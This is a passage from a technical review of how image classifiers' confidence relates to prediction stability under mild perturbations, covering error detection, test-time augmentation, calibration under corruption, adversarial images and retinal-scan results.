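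Growing logits may account for part of this late rise, because they can weaken the attack. The attack follows the gradient of cross-entropy, in which the correct class's logit has a weight of $1-p_y$. In 32-bit arithmetic, this weight rounds to zero once the margin exceeds about 17. The attack then loses the part of the gradient that would lower the correct class's logit, and the network may appear more robust than it is. An attack on the logit margin instead of the loss would avoid this problem.

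Ren and colleagues' curve may also be flat because they stopped training before a late rise in stability could begin. With 50,000 training images and batches of 256, their 100 epochs amount to about 19,600 steps, roughly a tenth of Humayun and colleagues' run. However, Humayun and colleagues removed batch normalization from their ResNet-18 and found no delayed robustness in networks that had it. A standard ResNet-18, which uses batch normalization, might therefore show no late rise even after 1,000 epochs.

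## Confidence, stability and errors on clean images

In October 2026, Kalita and Singh found in a study of 201 evaluations that a fully trained network's predictions tend to be more stable under mild changes to the image when their logit margins are larger. On clean images, stability added almost nothing to confidence for identifying wrong predictions, and a score built from stability separated right predictions from wrong ones less well than confidence did. However, averaging the outputs for several altered copies of an image sometimes beat confidence, so altered copies can hold useful information that a count of changed predictions misses.

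### The flip inequality

The theory starts from an inequality that holds for every classifier and every kind of perturbation. Let $g$ be the clean image's logit margin and let $\Delta$ be the logit displacement, which is the altered image's logits minus the clean image's. If the predicted class changes, then

$$g\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

To prove this, suppose the prediction changes from class $a$ to class $b$. On the clean image, the logit of $b$ is at least $g$ below that of $a$, because $g$ is the gap to the closest competitor. On the altered image, the logit of $b$ is at least as high as that of $a$. The perturbation must therefore have raised $b$ relative to $a$ by at least $g$, which gives

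$$g\le\Delta_b-\Delta_a\le|\Delta_a|+|\Delta_b|\le\sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_a^2+\Delta_b^2}\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The third step holds because $2(\Delta_a^2+\Delta_b^2)$ exceeds $(|\Delta_a|+|\Delta_b|)^2$ by $(|\Delta_a|-|\Delta_b|)^2$, which is never negative. The last step holds because the length of $\Delta$ includes the entries for all classes, not just these two.

An image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 has a margin of 3, so flipping its predicted class requires a logit displacement of at least 3/√2, or about 2.12. The shortest displacement that reaches a tie lowers the first logit and raises the second by 1.5 each, giving 2.5, 2.5 and 0. A perturbation that changes only the first or second logit has to move it by 3 to reach a tie.

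A long displacement does not always flip the prediction. For example, adding 5 to all three logits moves the logit vector a distance of 8.66 but leaves the prediction and the confidence unchanged.

The inequality alone also doesn't make confidence a guide to stability, because the clean pass gives the margin but not the displacement. If displacements grew in proportion to margins, confident predictions could flip as often as less confident ones. Kalita and Singh measured the displacements in convolutional networks and found almost no rank correlation with the margin (−0.02), so images with small margins flipped more often mainly because a smaller displacement was enough to flip them.

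### Networks, images and perturbations

The 201 evaluations cover five groups of networks, each run with three random seeds. "Frozen" means the hidden layers kept their ImageNet weights and only a new output layer was trained.

| Group | Networks | Layers trained on the dataset | Datasets | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 4 | Output layer | All four | 48 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 3 | Output layer | All four | 36 |
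| Fully trained networks | 14 | All | CIFAR-10 | 42 |
| Mixed frozen architectures | 13 | Output layer | CIFAR-10 | 39 |
| Ensembles on the four frozen convolutional networks | 4 | Five output layers each | All but STL-10 | 36 |

The datasets are CIFAR-10, OCTMNIST (retinal scans), STL-10 (96 × 96 pixel photographs in ten classes) and Intel-Scene (150 × 150 pixel pictures in six classes, such as forest and street). Each run scored 1,000 images.

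The perturbations are the same six mild changes as before, from a 2-degree rotation to JPEG compression. On STL-10 and Intel-Scene, none changed more than 5.2% of the frozen convolutional networks' predictions. To check that the perturbations did not alter what the pictures show, Kalita and Singh gave 360 perturbed images to a vision-language model, which assigned the original class to every one. No human raters repeated the check.

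Label stability, the share of the six copies that keep the clean prediction, makes up half of the consistency score. The other half comes from confidence deviation, which is the average absolute change in confidence:

$$\text{consistency}=\tfrac12\,\text{label stability}+\tfrac12\,(1-\text{confidence deviation})$$

If five of the six copies keep their class and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the label stability is 0.83 and the consistency score is 0.89. Confidence deviation compares the largest probabilities even if they belong to different classes, so a prediction that changes from "cat" at 0.7 to "dog" at 0.7 has a deviation of zero.

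### Whether confident predictions are more stable

Within each run, the rank correlation between margin and label stability across images ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 depending on the network and dataset, and averaged 0.55. More confident predictions were usually more stable, but there were many exceptions.

A correlation of 0.55 may understate the relationship, because label stability can take only seven values and most images keep their class in all six copies. If 80% of the images are tied at 1, the rank correlation cannot exceed about 0.70, even if every unstable image has a smaller margin than every stable one. Han and colleagues used a finer measure of stability under Gaussian noise, which avoids this problem, and found only weak correlations with confidence in ordinary networks. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they don't give a single figure for how strongly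 confidence and stability are correlated.

When Kalita and Singh controlled for confidence, the correlation between margin and label stability fell to between −0.03 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.07. They conclude that stability is mostly a "re-expression of confidence". This partial correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the margin and confidence are almost the same measurement. With $m$ for margin, $s$ for label stability and $c$ for confidence, the partial correlation is

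$$\rho_{ms\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{ms}-\rho_{mc}\,\rho_{sc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{mc}^2)(1-\rho_{sc}^2)}}$$

Suppose margin and confidence have a correlation of 0.99 and each has a correlation of 0.55 with label stability. The partial correlation between margin and stability, controlling for confidence, is then 0.05, although neither score explains most of the variation in stability. The drop to 0.07 therefore shows that margin adds little information about stability beyond confidence, but confidence may still leave much of the variation unexplained.

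Confidence is even less useful for comparing different networks. Kalita and Singh trained two output layers on the same CIFAR-10 features, one fully and one for only 50 steps. The fully trained layer had an average confidence of 0.963 and a label stability of 0.943. The other had an average confidence of only 0.255, but its label stability was 0.909 and its accuracy was 79.3%. Its logits were too close together for high confidence, but the mild perturbations rarely changed which one was largest.

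### When stability can reveal errors

A prediction that flips under a 2-degree rotation looks suspicious. But if nearly all such predictions have low confidence, the rotation reveals nothing new about whether they are correct. Kalita and Singh turn this idea into a redundancy condition:

1. Label stability and confidence deviation depend only on the clean logits and the six displacements, since adding a displacement to the clean logits gives the altered ones.
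2. Among images with the same clean logits, the displacements have the same distribution for correct and incorrect predictions.
3. For a given set of clean logits, stability and deviation then have no bearing on the probability that the prediction is correct.
4. No score computed from the logits, stability and deviation can have a higher AUROC than the probability of being correct given the logits alone.

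The first step is true by definition. The second is the only assumption about the network and the data. The third follows from the first two, and the fourth follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

Suppose a network gives 100 images identical logits and classifies 80 of them correctly. If a perturbation flips 10% of the correct predictions and 10% of the wrong ones, the original prediction was correct for 80% of the images that flipped and 80% of those that didn't, so the flips don't help identify errors. If it instead flips 5% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, the original prediction was correct for only 29% of the images that flipped, compared with 88% of the others. The flips now help identify errors because wrong predictions flip more often than correct ones, even though all 100 have the same confidence.

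To test the assumption, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each of 84 runs with frozen networks into ten groups by margin and checked whether correct predictions within each group had shorter displacements than wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely above chance, and only 37 runs exceeded 0.5. Label stability did slightly better, at 0.535. Adding both measures to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003 on average.

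This is good evidence that the length of the displacement gives little information about errors, but the test holds only the margin roughly constant, while the full condition holds all the logits fixed. The test also ignores the direction of the displacement, which determines whether the predicted class gains or loses relative to the others. It uses only groups with at least five correct and five wrong predictions, which tends to exclude groups with large margins, where errors are rare and a second signal would be most valuable.

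Even if the condition holds, softmax confidence may not be the best score computed from the clean logits. Cattelan and Silva note that it is the best if the softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities, but some networks are far from this ideal. For one of their 84 ImageNet classifiers, an EfficientNet-V2-XL, no confidence threshold brought the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. When they centred the logits, divided them by their norm and used the largest as the score, a threshold could accept 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%. If a stability score beats softmax confidence in such a network, it may do so only because softmax confidence uses the logits poorly.

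### Finding errors with confidence and with consistency

The AUROCs in the following table count correct predictions as positives.

| Group | Confidence | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Fully trained networks | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
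| Mixed frozen architectures | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles | 0.854 | – | 0.786 | 0.678 |

Confidence beat the consistency score in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, confidence led by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073) and was ahead for every combination of network and dataset. The consistency score was ahead in 6 of the 36 transformer runs, all on STL-10, in 3 of the 42 runs with fully trained networks, and in none of the runs in the other two groups.

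The size of the difference depends on the network. On CIFAR-10 alone, it was 0.081 for the frozen convolutional networks and 0.016 for the fully trained ones. The frozen networks learned their features from much larger ImageNet pictures and received enlarged 32 × 32 images, which may make their responses to small changes less informative. The two groups also contain different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

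Label stability does worst partly because it is coarse. A score with only two values has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of correct and wrong predictions that have the higher value. If 93% of correct predictions and 60% of wrong ones stay the same under all six changes, a score that records only whether this happened has an AUROC of 0.665. Many wrong predictions are then tied with correct ones, whereas confidence can still rank them. Estimating stability from hundreds of noisy copies would break many of these ties, so the figures for label stability don't show how well a precise measure of stability would do.

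The same problem affects the result for confident predictions. About 600 images per run had a confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of these predictions were wrong. Within this group, label stability was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.508, while the consistency score reached 0.692 and the margin 0.773. If almost all confident predictions keep their label under the six changes, label stability gives almost all of them the same score, and its AUROC will be near 0.5 even if stronger noise would reveal a difference. But the result shows that this test fails to find confident mistakes, which are the ones confidence is most likely to miss.

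Changing the consistency score did not help much. One version replaced the change in confidence with the total difference between the clean and altered probabilities, and another rescaled confidence deviation to run from 0 to 1. They raised the AUROC for the frozen convolutional networks from 0.819 to 0.828 and 0.833, well below the 0.876 for confidence. Tuning the weights of the score's two components made no noticeable difference. Combining the scores with confidence and margin did not help either. Adding label stability to a model that used confidence and margin raised its AUROC by 0.001, while adding both label stability and confidence deviation lowered it by 0.001.

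The consistency score also takes much longer to compute. It needs seven passes per image, but the measured slowdown was 7.9 times for VGG-16 and 15.2 times for MobileNetV2, presumably because making the altered copies takes time too.

Other alternatives have also shown little advantage over softmax confidence. Bernhardt compared nine scores on six medical datasets in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* and found that no advanced method consistently outperformed softmax confidence. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested the distance between an image's features and the centre of its predicted class. For finding the errors of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923, while a model that combined confidence, softmax entropy and this distance had an AUROC of 0.881. The test used a single network, and the combined model learned from only 76 errors, so its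 lower AUROC may partly reflect a poor fit.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examine such redundancy in more detail. They measured how unusual an image's features were, either for its predicted class or for the training set as a whole. Used alone, the class-based measure had an AUROC 5.6 percentage points higher than the other. When they combined each measure with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already contained most of the information about errors that the class-based measure provided. The remaining useful information came from feature directions that contribute little to separating the classes, and it helped most in networks whose confidence predicted errors poorly.

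### Averaging altered copies and measuring their disagreement

Test-time augmentation runs several altered copies of an image through a network and combines the outputs. For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh averaged the outputs over horizontal flips and two-pixel shifts and used the average's confidence as the score. Its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. In the group of mixed frozen architectures, the two scores tied at 0.865. When the score was instead the share of the same copies that agreed on a class, the AUROC was only 0.742.

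Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement is only a second, noisier view of the same information. Part of the difference may be that averaging reflects whether confidence rises or falls, which an absolute change does not. For example, suppose two images both have a confidence of 0.80. If two altered copies of the first have a confidence of 0.70 in the same class and two altered copies of the second have 0.90, the confidence deviation is 0.10 for both images, but the averages over all three versions are 0.73 and 0.87.

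The success of averaging also limits the redundancy argument. An averaged output, like label stability, depends only on the clean logits and the displacements. If flips and shifts met the redundancy condition, the average could not beat the best score computed from the clean logits. Averaging therefore succeeds either because flips and shifts provide new information about errors or because ordinary confidence uses the logits poorly in these networks. The study does not show which.

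Disagreement is also already part of the uncertainty of an average. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, use this fact to compare scores for ensembles, which combine several models instead of several copies of an image. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For any $M$ predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ with average $\bar p$,

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)+D$$

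where $H$ is the entropy and $D$ is the disagreement between the predictions. Ranking images by $D$ alone discards the first term, the doubt within each prediction. Suppose a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for both copies of one image, and 0.99 and 0.80 for the copies of another. The disagreement is zero for the first image and 0.06 for the second, so the second looks more doubtful. The entropy of the average is 0.69 for the first and 0.34 for the second, which correctly identifies the coin toss as the more doubtful prediction.

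In simulations, Bernardino and Aparicio sent the most doubtful 10% of cases to a reviewer. Ranking cases by disagreement caught a share of the errors 13 to 65 percentage points lower than ranking them by the entropy of the average prediction. The simulated models' errors were independent apart from a shared component, so these figures don't carry over to altered copies of an image. The identity still applies to such copies because it holds for any set of probabilities.

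Two older papers support the view that altered copies of an image contain information about errors, but that disagreement between predictions is a poor way to extract it. In *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) expected that flipping, blurring or recolouring an image would change correct predictions less than wrong ones. For a network with about 70% accuracy on STL-10, the divergence between its outputs on clean and altered images had an AUROC between 0.708 and 0.809, depending on the alteration. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.807, so disagreement at best matched it.

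They then trained a small network to recognise errors from the logits. It reached 0.813 from the clean image's logits alone and 0.846 when it also received those of five altered copies. This gain of 0.033 is far larger than any Kalita and Singh obtained on clean images by adding label stability and confidence deviation to confidence. The small network could use the direction of every change, and converting an image to grey is a stronger alteration than most of the six mild ones. The result suggests that the redundancy condition doesn't hold for all harmless-looking alterations.

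Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) replaced the trained detector with an average in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*. They kept the class predicted for the clean image and averaged that class's softmax probability over the clean image and its altered copies. The table gives their ranking score, which is 100 if every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one and 0 if the order is reversed.

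| Dataset | Network | Confidence | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-8 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-8 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| STL-10 | Wide ResNet | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | VGG-8 | 69.0 | 83.9 |

Most gains were about one point, including on ImageNet's larger images. The gain was much larger for house numbers, where the share of images the network could accept with a 1% error rate rose from 17% to 56%. However, ordinary confidence was an unusually poor score for this network. Bahat and Shakhnarovich also chose the alterations for each dataset by testing them on a separate set of labelled images, but did not tune confidence in this way.

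Averaging has a mathematical justification, which Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, works out for squared error. If $y$ is the true value and $h_1,\dots,h_m$ are the outputs for $m$ versions of an image with average $\bar h$, then

$$(y-\bar h)^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y-h_i)^2-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(h_i-\bar h)^2$$

The error of the average equals the average error minus the disagreement between the versions, so it can never exceed the average error. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 for the clean image and 0.7 and 0.5 for two altered copies. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, with an average of 0.117. The disagreement is 0.027, and the averaged probability of 0.7 has an error of 0.09. This is lower than the average error but much higher than the clean image's error of 0.01. Averaging therefore helps only if the altered copies are not much harder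 to classify than the original.

Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can sharply lower accuracy, as Medeiros (2026) shows in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*. Four networks, all trained on unaltered images, classified three kinds of medical images, each 28 × 28 pixels. Each prediction was averaged over 50 copies altered with flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur and colour changes, and the average left out the clean image. Averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and image type. For a ResNet-18 on tissue images, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. Even if averaging improves accuracy overall, it can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones, as Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*. Keeping the clean prediction and using the average only as a confidence score, as Bahat and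 Shakhnarovich did, avoids this risk.

### Mild perturbations, small images and frozen networks

Kalita and Singh mostly tested perturbations too weak to change many predictions. Stronger versions of the same six perturbations made error detection worse, possibly because they also changed many correct predictions. In the fully trained networks, the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 at the mildest of five strengths to 0.755 at the strongest. The results for flips and shifts suggest that some other alterations work better.

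Their label stability also differs from the stability under Gaussian noise that Han and colleagues measured. Only one of the six copies of each image contains random noise, a single draw with σ = 0.01. A network could keep its prediction under a slight rotation, a blur and faint noise but change it in most trials at σ = 0.1. The rank correlation of 0.55 therefore describes stability under this particular set of mild changes.

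Most of the evidence comes from frozen networks and images no larger than 150 × 150 pixels. The only fully trained group in the main comparison classified CIFAR-10 images, and it had the smallest deficit for consistency and the clearest gain from averaging. Other people had trained these 14 networks once each, so the three seeds varied the test images and the noise but not the training. The study did not test whether the deficit would shrink further in networks trained fully on large photographs.

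The redundancy also applies only to clean images. On images with added noise and under adversarial attacks, where confidence was misleading, the consistency score detected errors that confidence did not.

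## Cases in which confidence and stability disagree

On clean images, measuring stability as well as confidence barely helps find errors. It helps more when something distorts the confidence. Kalita and Singh found that noise and adversarial perturbations made networks confident in predictions that a slight blur or rotation could change. They also found that a barely trained network made stable predictions with low confidence, and that networks for retinal scans made many wrong predictions that were mostly stable.

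### Confident but unstable: noisy images

Kalita and Singh tested their 14 fully trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They applied their six mild changes to these already corrupted images. With all corruptions pooled, the consistency score separated right from wrong predictions slightly less well than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.828 compared with 0.835.

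The consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of random pixel noise. It was about 0.04 worse on blurred images and no better on weather effects and digital artefacts.

Confidence was also most misleading on noisy images, where its average exceeded accuracy by 0.38. Across the 19 corruptions, adding label stability and confidence deviation to a model that used confidence tended to help more when overconfidence was greater (rank correlation 0.88).

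A classifier can become overconfident even as its confidence falls, if its accuracy falls further. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, corrupted photographs that a ResNet-50 sorted into 25 broad categories. Corruptions strong enough to lower its accuracy by about 30 percentage points lowered its average confidence by only 18.6 points.

Blurring exposes noise-driven predictions because it weakens noise more than the picture. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours. Independent noise partly cancels in that average, while shapes that cover many pixels survive. The blur Kalita and Singh used is very light but still reduces the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by about 36%.

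Suppose a two-class linear network gives two noisy photographs the same margin of 2.2, and so the same confidence of 0.90. In the first, the object contributes 3 to the margin and the noise contributes −0.8. In the second, the object contributes −1 and the noise contributes 3.2, so removing the noise would flip the prediction. If blurring cuts the noise's contribution by 36% and leaves the object's unchanged, the first margin rises to 2.49 (confidence 0.92) and the second falls to 1.05 (confidence 0.74).

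The two photographs have identical logits before blurring but different logits afterward, so the redundancy condition fails. In the experiment, a score computed from the blurred copy alone used two passes per image instead of seven and had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin.

### Noise and calibration in other studies

Independent measurements also show that noise is unusually bad for confidence calibration. In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ViT-B/16 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. They also tried two corrections fitted to clean images: ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all images, and their own method, which uses a higher temperature for images whose confidence ranks low.

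| Corruption | ECE, mildest | ECE, strongest | Strongest, temperature scaling | Strongest, rank-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.202 | 0.572 | 0.503 | 0.203 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.254 | 0.555 | 0.487 | 0.187 |
| Shot noise | 0.182 | 0.547 | 0.485 | 0.197 |
| Contrast | 0.110 | 0.497 | 0.450 | 0.196 |
| JPEG compression | 0.179 | 0.276 | 0.244 | 0.063 |
| Zoom blur | 0.132 | 0.182 | 0.160 | 0.033 |
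| Brightness | 0.112 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.031 |

A temperature chosen on clean images barely helped under strong noise. The rank-based temperature helped much more, but it is designed to preserve the order of the predictions, so it can't move noise-driven errors down the ranking as blurring did. Loss of contrast also caused severe miscalibration, and blurring has no obvious way of exposing the resulting errors, since there is no noise to average out.

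### Why the gain did not transfer

Using confidence and consistency together requires a rule for weighing them. Kalita and Singh fitted such a rule to labelled images and tested it on the noise corruptions. The gain over confidence alone depended heavily on which images they used to fit the rule.

| Images used to fit the rule | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same noise corruption | 0.13 |
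| All other corruptions, including the other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Clean images | 0.009 |
| All corruptions except noise | 0.002 |

A rule fitted to the other families made error detection worse by 0.046 for blur and 0.012 for digital artefacts. Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency helps only under kinds of shift that someone has already observed and labelled.

That conclusion applies to the fitted rule. The plain consistency score needs no fitting, and it beat the margin on noise, so a user who knows that a camera produces noisy pictures could rank predictions by consistency without labelled examples. The user would need to know that noise is the problem, because ranking by consistency would do harm on blurred pictures. Blur's success as a single test is also less certain than its AUROC suggests, because Kalita and Singh chose it as the best of the six changes after seeing the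 results.

Confidence is generally better than stability at detecting a shift in the data. Kalita and Singh set a threshold for detecting a shift on some corruptions and tested it on others. Confidence reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on shifted and unshifted data) of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for label stability and 0.72 for the consistency score. Confidence also gave better estimates of accuracy on unlabeled corrupted images, with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.124 for the consistency score. Average confidence can reveal a shift even when it falls less than accuracy does.

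Responses to artificial corruption do carry over to real cameras in a different task, identifying which correct predictions will fail later. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used recaptures, which are pictures photographed again from a screen or a print. For each of 44 classifiers, they averaged the correct class's probability over 18 artificial corruptions of each image the classifier got right. They then counted how many of the failures on mild recaptures were among the 20% of images with the lowest averages.

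| How the 20% were chosen | Screen failures found | Print failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Average under corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Average under natural transformations | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean image | 58% | 36% |

Choosing images at random would find about 20% of the failures. Clean confidence alone therefore gave about four fifths of the 18 extra passes' improvement over chance on the screen recaptures, and about two thirds on the prints. The remaining failures include images that had high clean confidence but were unstable under corruption. The type of alteration also mattered, because averaging over the same number of natural transformations was hardly better than using clean confidence.

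### Confident but unstable: adversarial images

An adversarial attack can be designed to inflate confidence, which noise does by accident. Kalita and Singh attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent and tested which scores could distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The smallest attack changed each pixel value by at most 2/255, or 0.8% of the range. They ran the same test on house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, which are outside the ten classes. The AUROCs below give the probability that a clean image has the higher score.

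| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 4/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Consistency score, six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Distance from class centres | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
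| Shift in the network's features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacked images usually had *higher* confidence than the clean ones. At 8/255, this held for almost every pair. Someone who accepted only the most confident predictions would accept the attacked images first. The consistency score ranked the clean image higher in most pairs, and it did better than confidence in all 42 runs at every attack size. On a mixture of clean and attacked images, it also separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.87 at the smallest attack size, compared with 0.32 for confidence.

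A likely explanation is that an attack tunes thousands of tiny pixel changes to work together. Rotating, blurring or compressing the image disturbs their arrangement, but faint random noise mostly leaves it intact because very little of the noise points in any one direction.

The figures for noise alone support this. At 2/255, the consistency score was only slightly better than chance. At 8/255 it was 0.061, so the attacked images were more consistent under faint noise than the clean ones. Confidence and consistency agreed in that case, and both were misleading. Whether an attacked prediction counts as "confident but unstable" therefore depends on the perturbation, and a test using only Gaussian noise of this size would have missed most of the larger attacks.

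The best detector at every attack size measured how far the same six changes moved the features in the network's last hidden layer, instead of counting flips. This distance also reflects movements that don't cross a decision boundary and so cause no flip.

An attacker who also optimises for stability can evade the consistency check, but far fewer of those attacks succeed.

Confidence worked well on the house numbers and the CIFAR-100 images, which nobody had altered to deceive the network, and the full consistency score was slightly worse. The noise-only version of the score beat confidence on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs. Kalita and Singh had not predicted this, and it did not happen again on CIFAR-100.

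### Unconfident but stable: the under-trained head

Kalita and Singh trained one output layer, or head, for only 50 steps, and it had low confidence but stable predictions. The table compares it with three other heads on the same ResNet-20 features. Two of those three left dropout on during testing. Dropout sets a random share of the features to zero, so the output of these two heads could change even when the image did not.

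| Head | Accuracy | Average confidence | Label stability | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.955 |
| Trained for 50 steps | 0.793 | 0.255 | 0.909 | 0.945 |
| Dropout, half the features | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.819 | 0.843 |
| Dropout, 90% of the features | 0.429 | 0.508 | 0.249 | 0.477 |

The 50-step head had half the confidence of the last head but more than three times its label stability. Ranking these heads by average confidence would put the least stable one above the 50-step head, which is almost as stable as the fully trained one.

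The scale of the logits can explain the low confidence. A ten-class network has a confidence of 0.255 when its winning logit leads each of the others by 1.13. Multiplying the logits by about 3.1 would raise the confidence to 0.793, which matches the head's accuracy, without changing the prediction on any clean or altered image. Low average confidence is therefore weak evidence of fragility until someone has checked the calibration.

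The consistency score fails in the opposite way, making this head look normal. Its value of 0.945 implies that confidence changed by only about 0.02 on average. Confidence was already so close to its minimum of 0.1 that it had little room to fall, and smaller changes give a higher score. None of the alternative versions of the score revealed the problem. Only comparing accuracy with confidence did, and that requires labels.

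A single under-trained head can distort a comparison between networks. Among the 13 frozen networks of different architectures, those with higher consistency on clean images seemed to withstand corruption better than their clean accuracy would suggest, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Much of this correlation came from one ShuffleNetV2 with such a head, which had an ECE of 0.59 and a consistency score of 0.949. After Kalita and Singh removed that network and refitted the trend on a logit scale, the correlation was 0.19 and no longer statistically significant.

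Underconfidence also occurs in networks trained without early stopping. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer ImageNet networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were more accurate than older ones but systematically underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer.

As corruption increased, the older networks became extremely overconfident, but the ECE of the newer ones fell. ECE can fall without a network responding better to each image, because accuracy can drop towards a confidence that was previously too low. For example, if corruption lowers a network's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.70 and its average confidence from 0.77 to 0.68, the gap between them shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images can therefore increase ECE on corrupted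 ones. Under the two strongest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose with corruption in every architecture instead of falling. They attributed the earlier fall to pretraining on large amounts of similar data. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with realistic changes such as new scanners and new patient populations. They found that networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. The two findings are compatible, because all the networks in the skin-lesion experiment had started from pretrained weights. Given both findings, the large overconfidence that Kalita and Singh measured on noisy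 CIFAR-10 images may not hold for a modern pretrained network.

### Stable but wrong: retinal scans

Kalita and Singh compare accuracy with stability through the consistency-accuracy gap, which is a network's accuracy minus its average consistency score:

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy}-\text{average consistency}$$

The frozen ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.629 and an average consistency of 0.930 on OCTMNIST, the set of retinal scans, so the gap was −0.301. The gap is easier to understand as average inconsistency minus the error rate (0.070 − 0.371). A large negative gap means that the network makes many more errors than we would expect from its instability.

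All 28 frozen networks in the main comparison had a negative gap. The gap was between −0.002 and −0.070 on the three sets of natural images, and between −0.281 and −0.364 on OCTMNIST. The wrong predictions on OCTMNIST must have been fairly stable. The ResNet-18's six altered copies changed 8.7% of its predictions there on average. Even if all of these changes were to the 37.1% of images it had classified wrongly, those wrong predictions would have kept their class in an average of 77% of the copies.

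Confidence was a better indicator of errors than stability, and a user who relied on stability alone would have trusted the networks far too much. The difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, which was 0.115, so this network's average confidence was at most 0.744, while its label stability was 0.913. Across the four frozen convolutional networks on OCTMNIST, confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.616 for label stability.

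One possible cause is that features learned from ImageNet photographs don't suit retinal scans. A network might then give stable answers based on features that don't distinguish the diseases. Kalita and Singh tested this by training the networks more thoroughly. The validation column gives results for a separate set of scans with the same mix of classes as the training set.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap, test | Gap, validation |
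|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, output layer only, 5 epochs | 0.629 | 0.913 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
| ResNet-18, output layer only, up to 30 epochs | 0.622 | 0.917 | −0.310 | −0.124 |
| ResNet-18, all layers fine-tuned | 0.742 | 0.877 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| ResNet-18, from scratch on retinal scans | 0.753 | 0.953 | −0.206 | −0.078 |
| MobileNetV2, output layer only, 5 epochs | 0.651 | 0.918 | −0.281 | −0.098 |
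| MobileNetV2, all layers fine-tuned | 0.739 | 0.813 | −0.123 | +0.002 |

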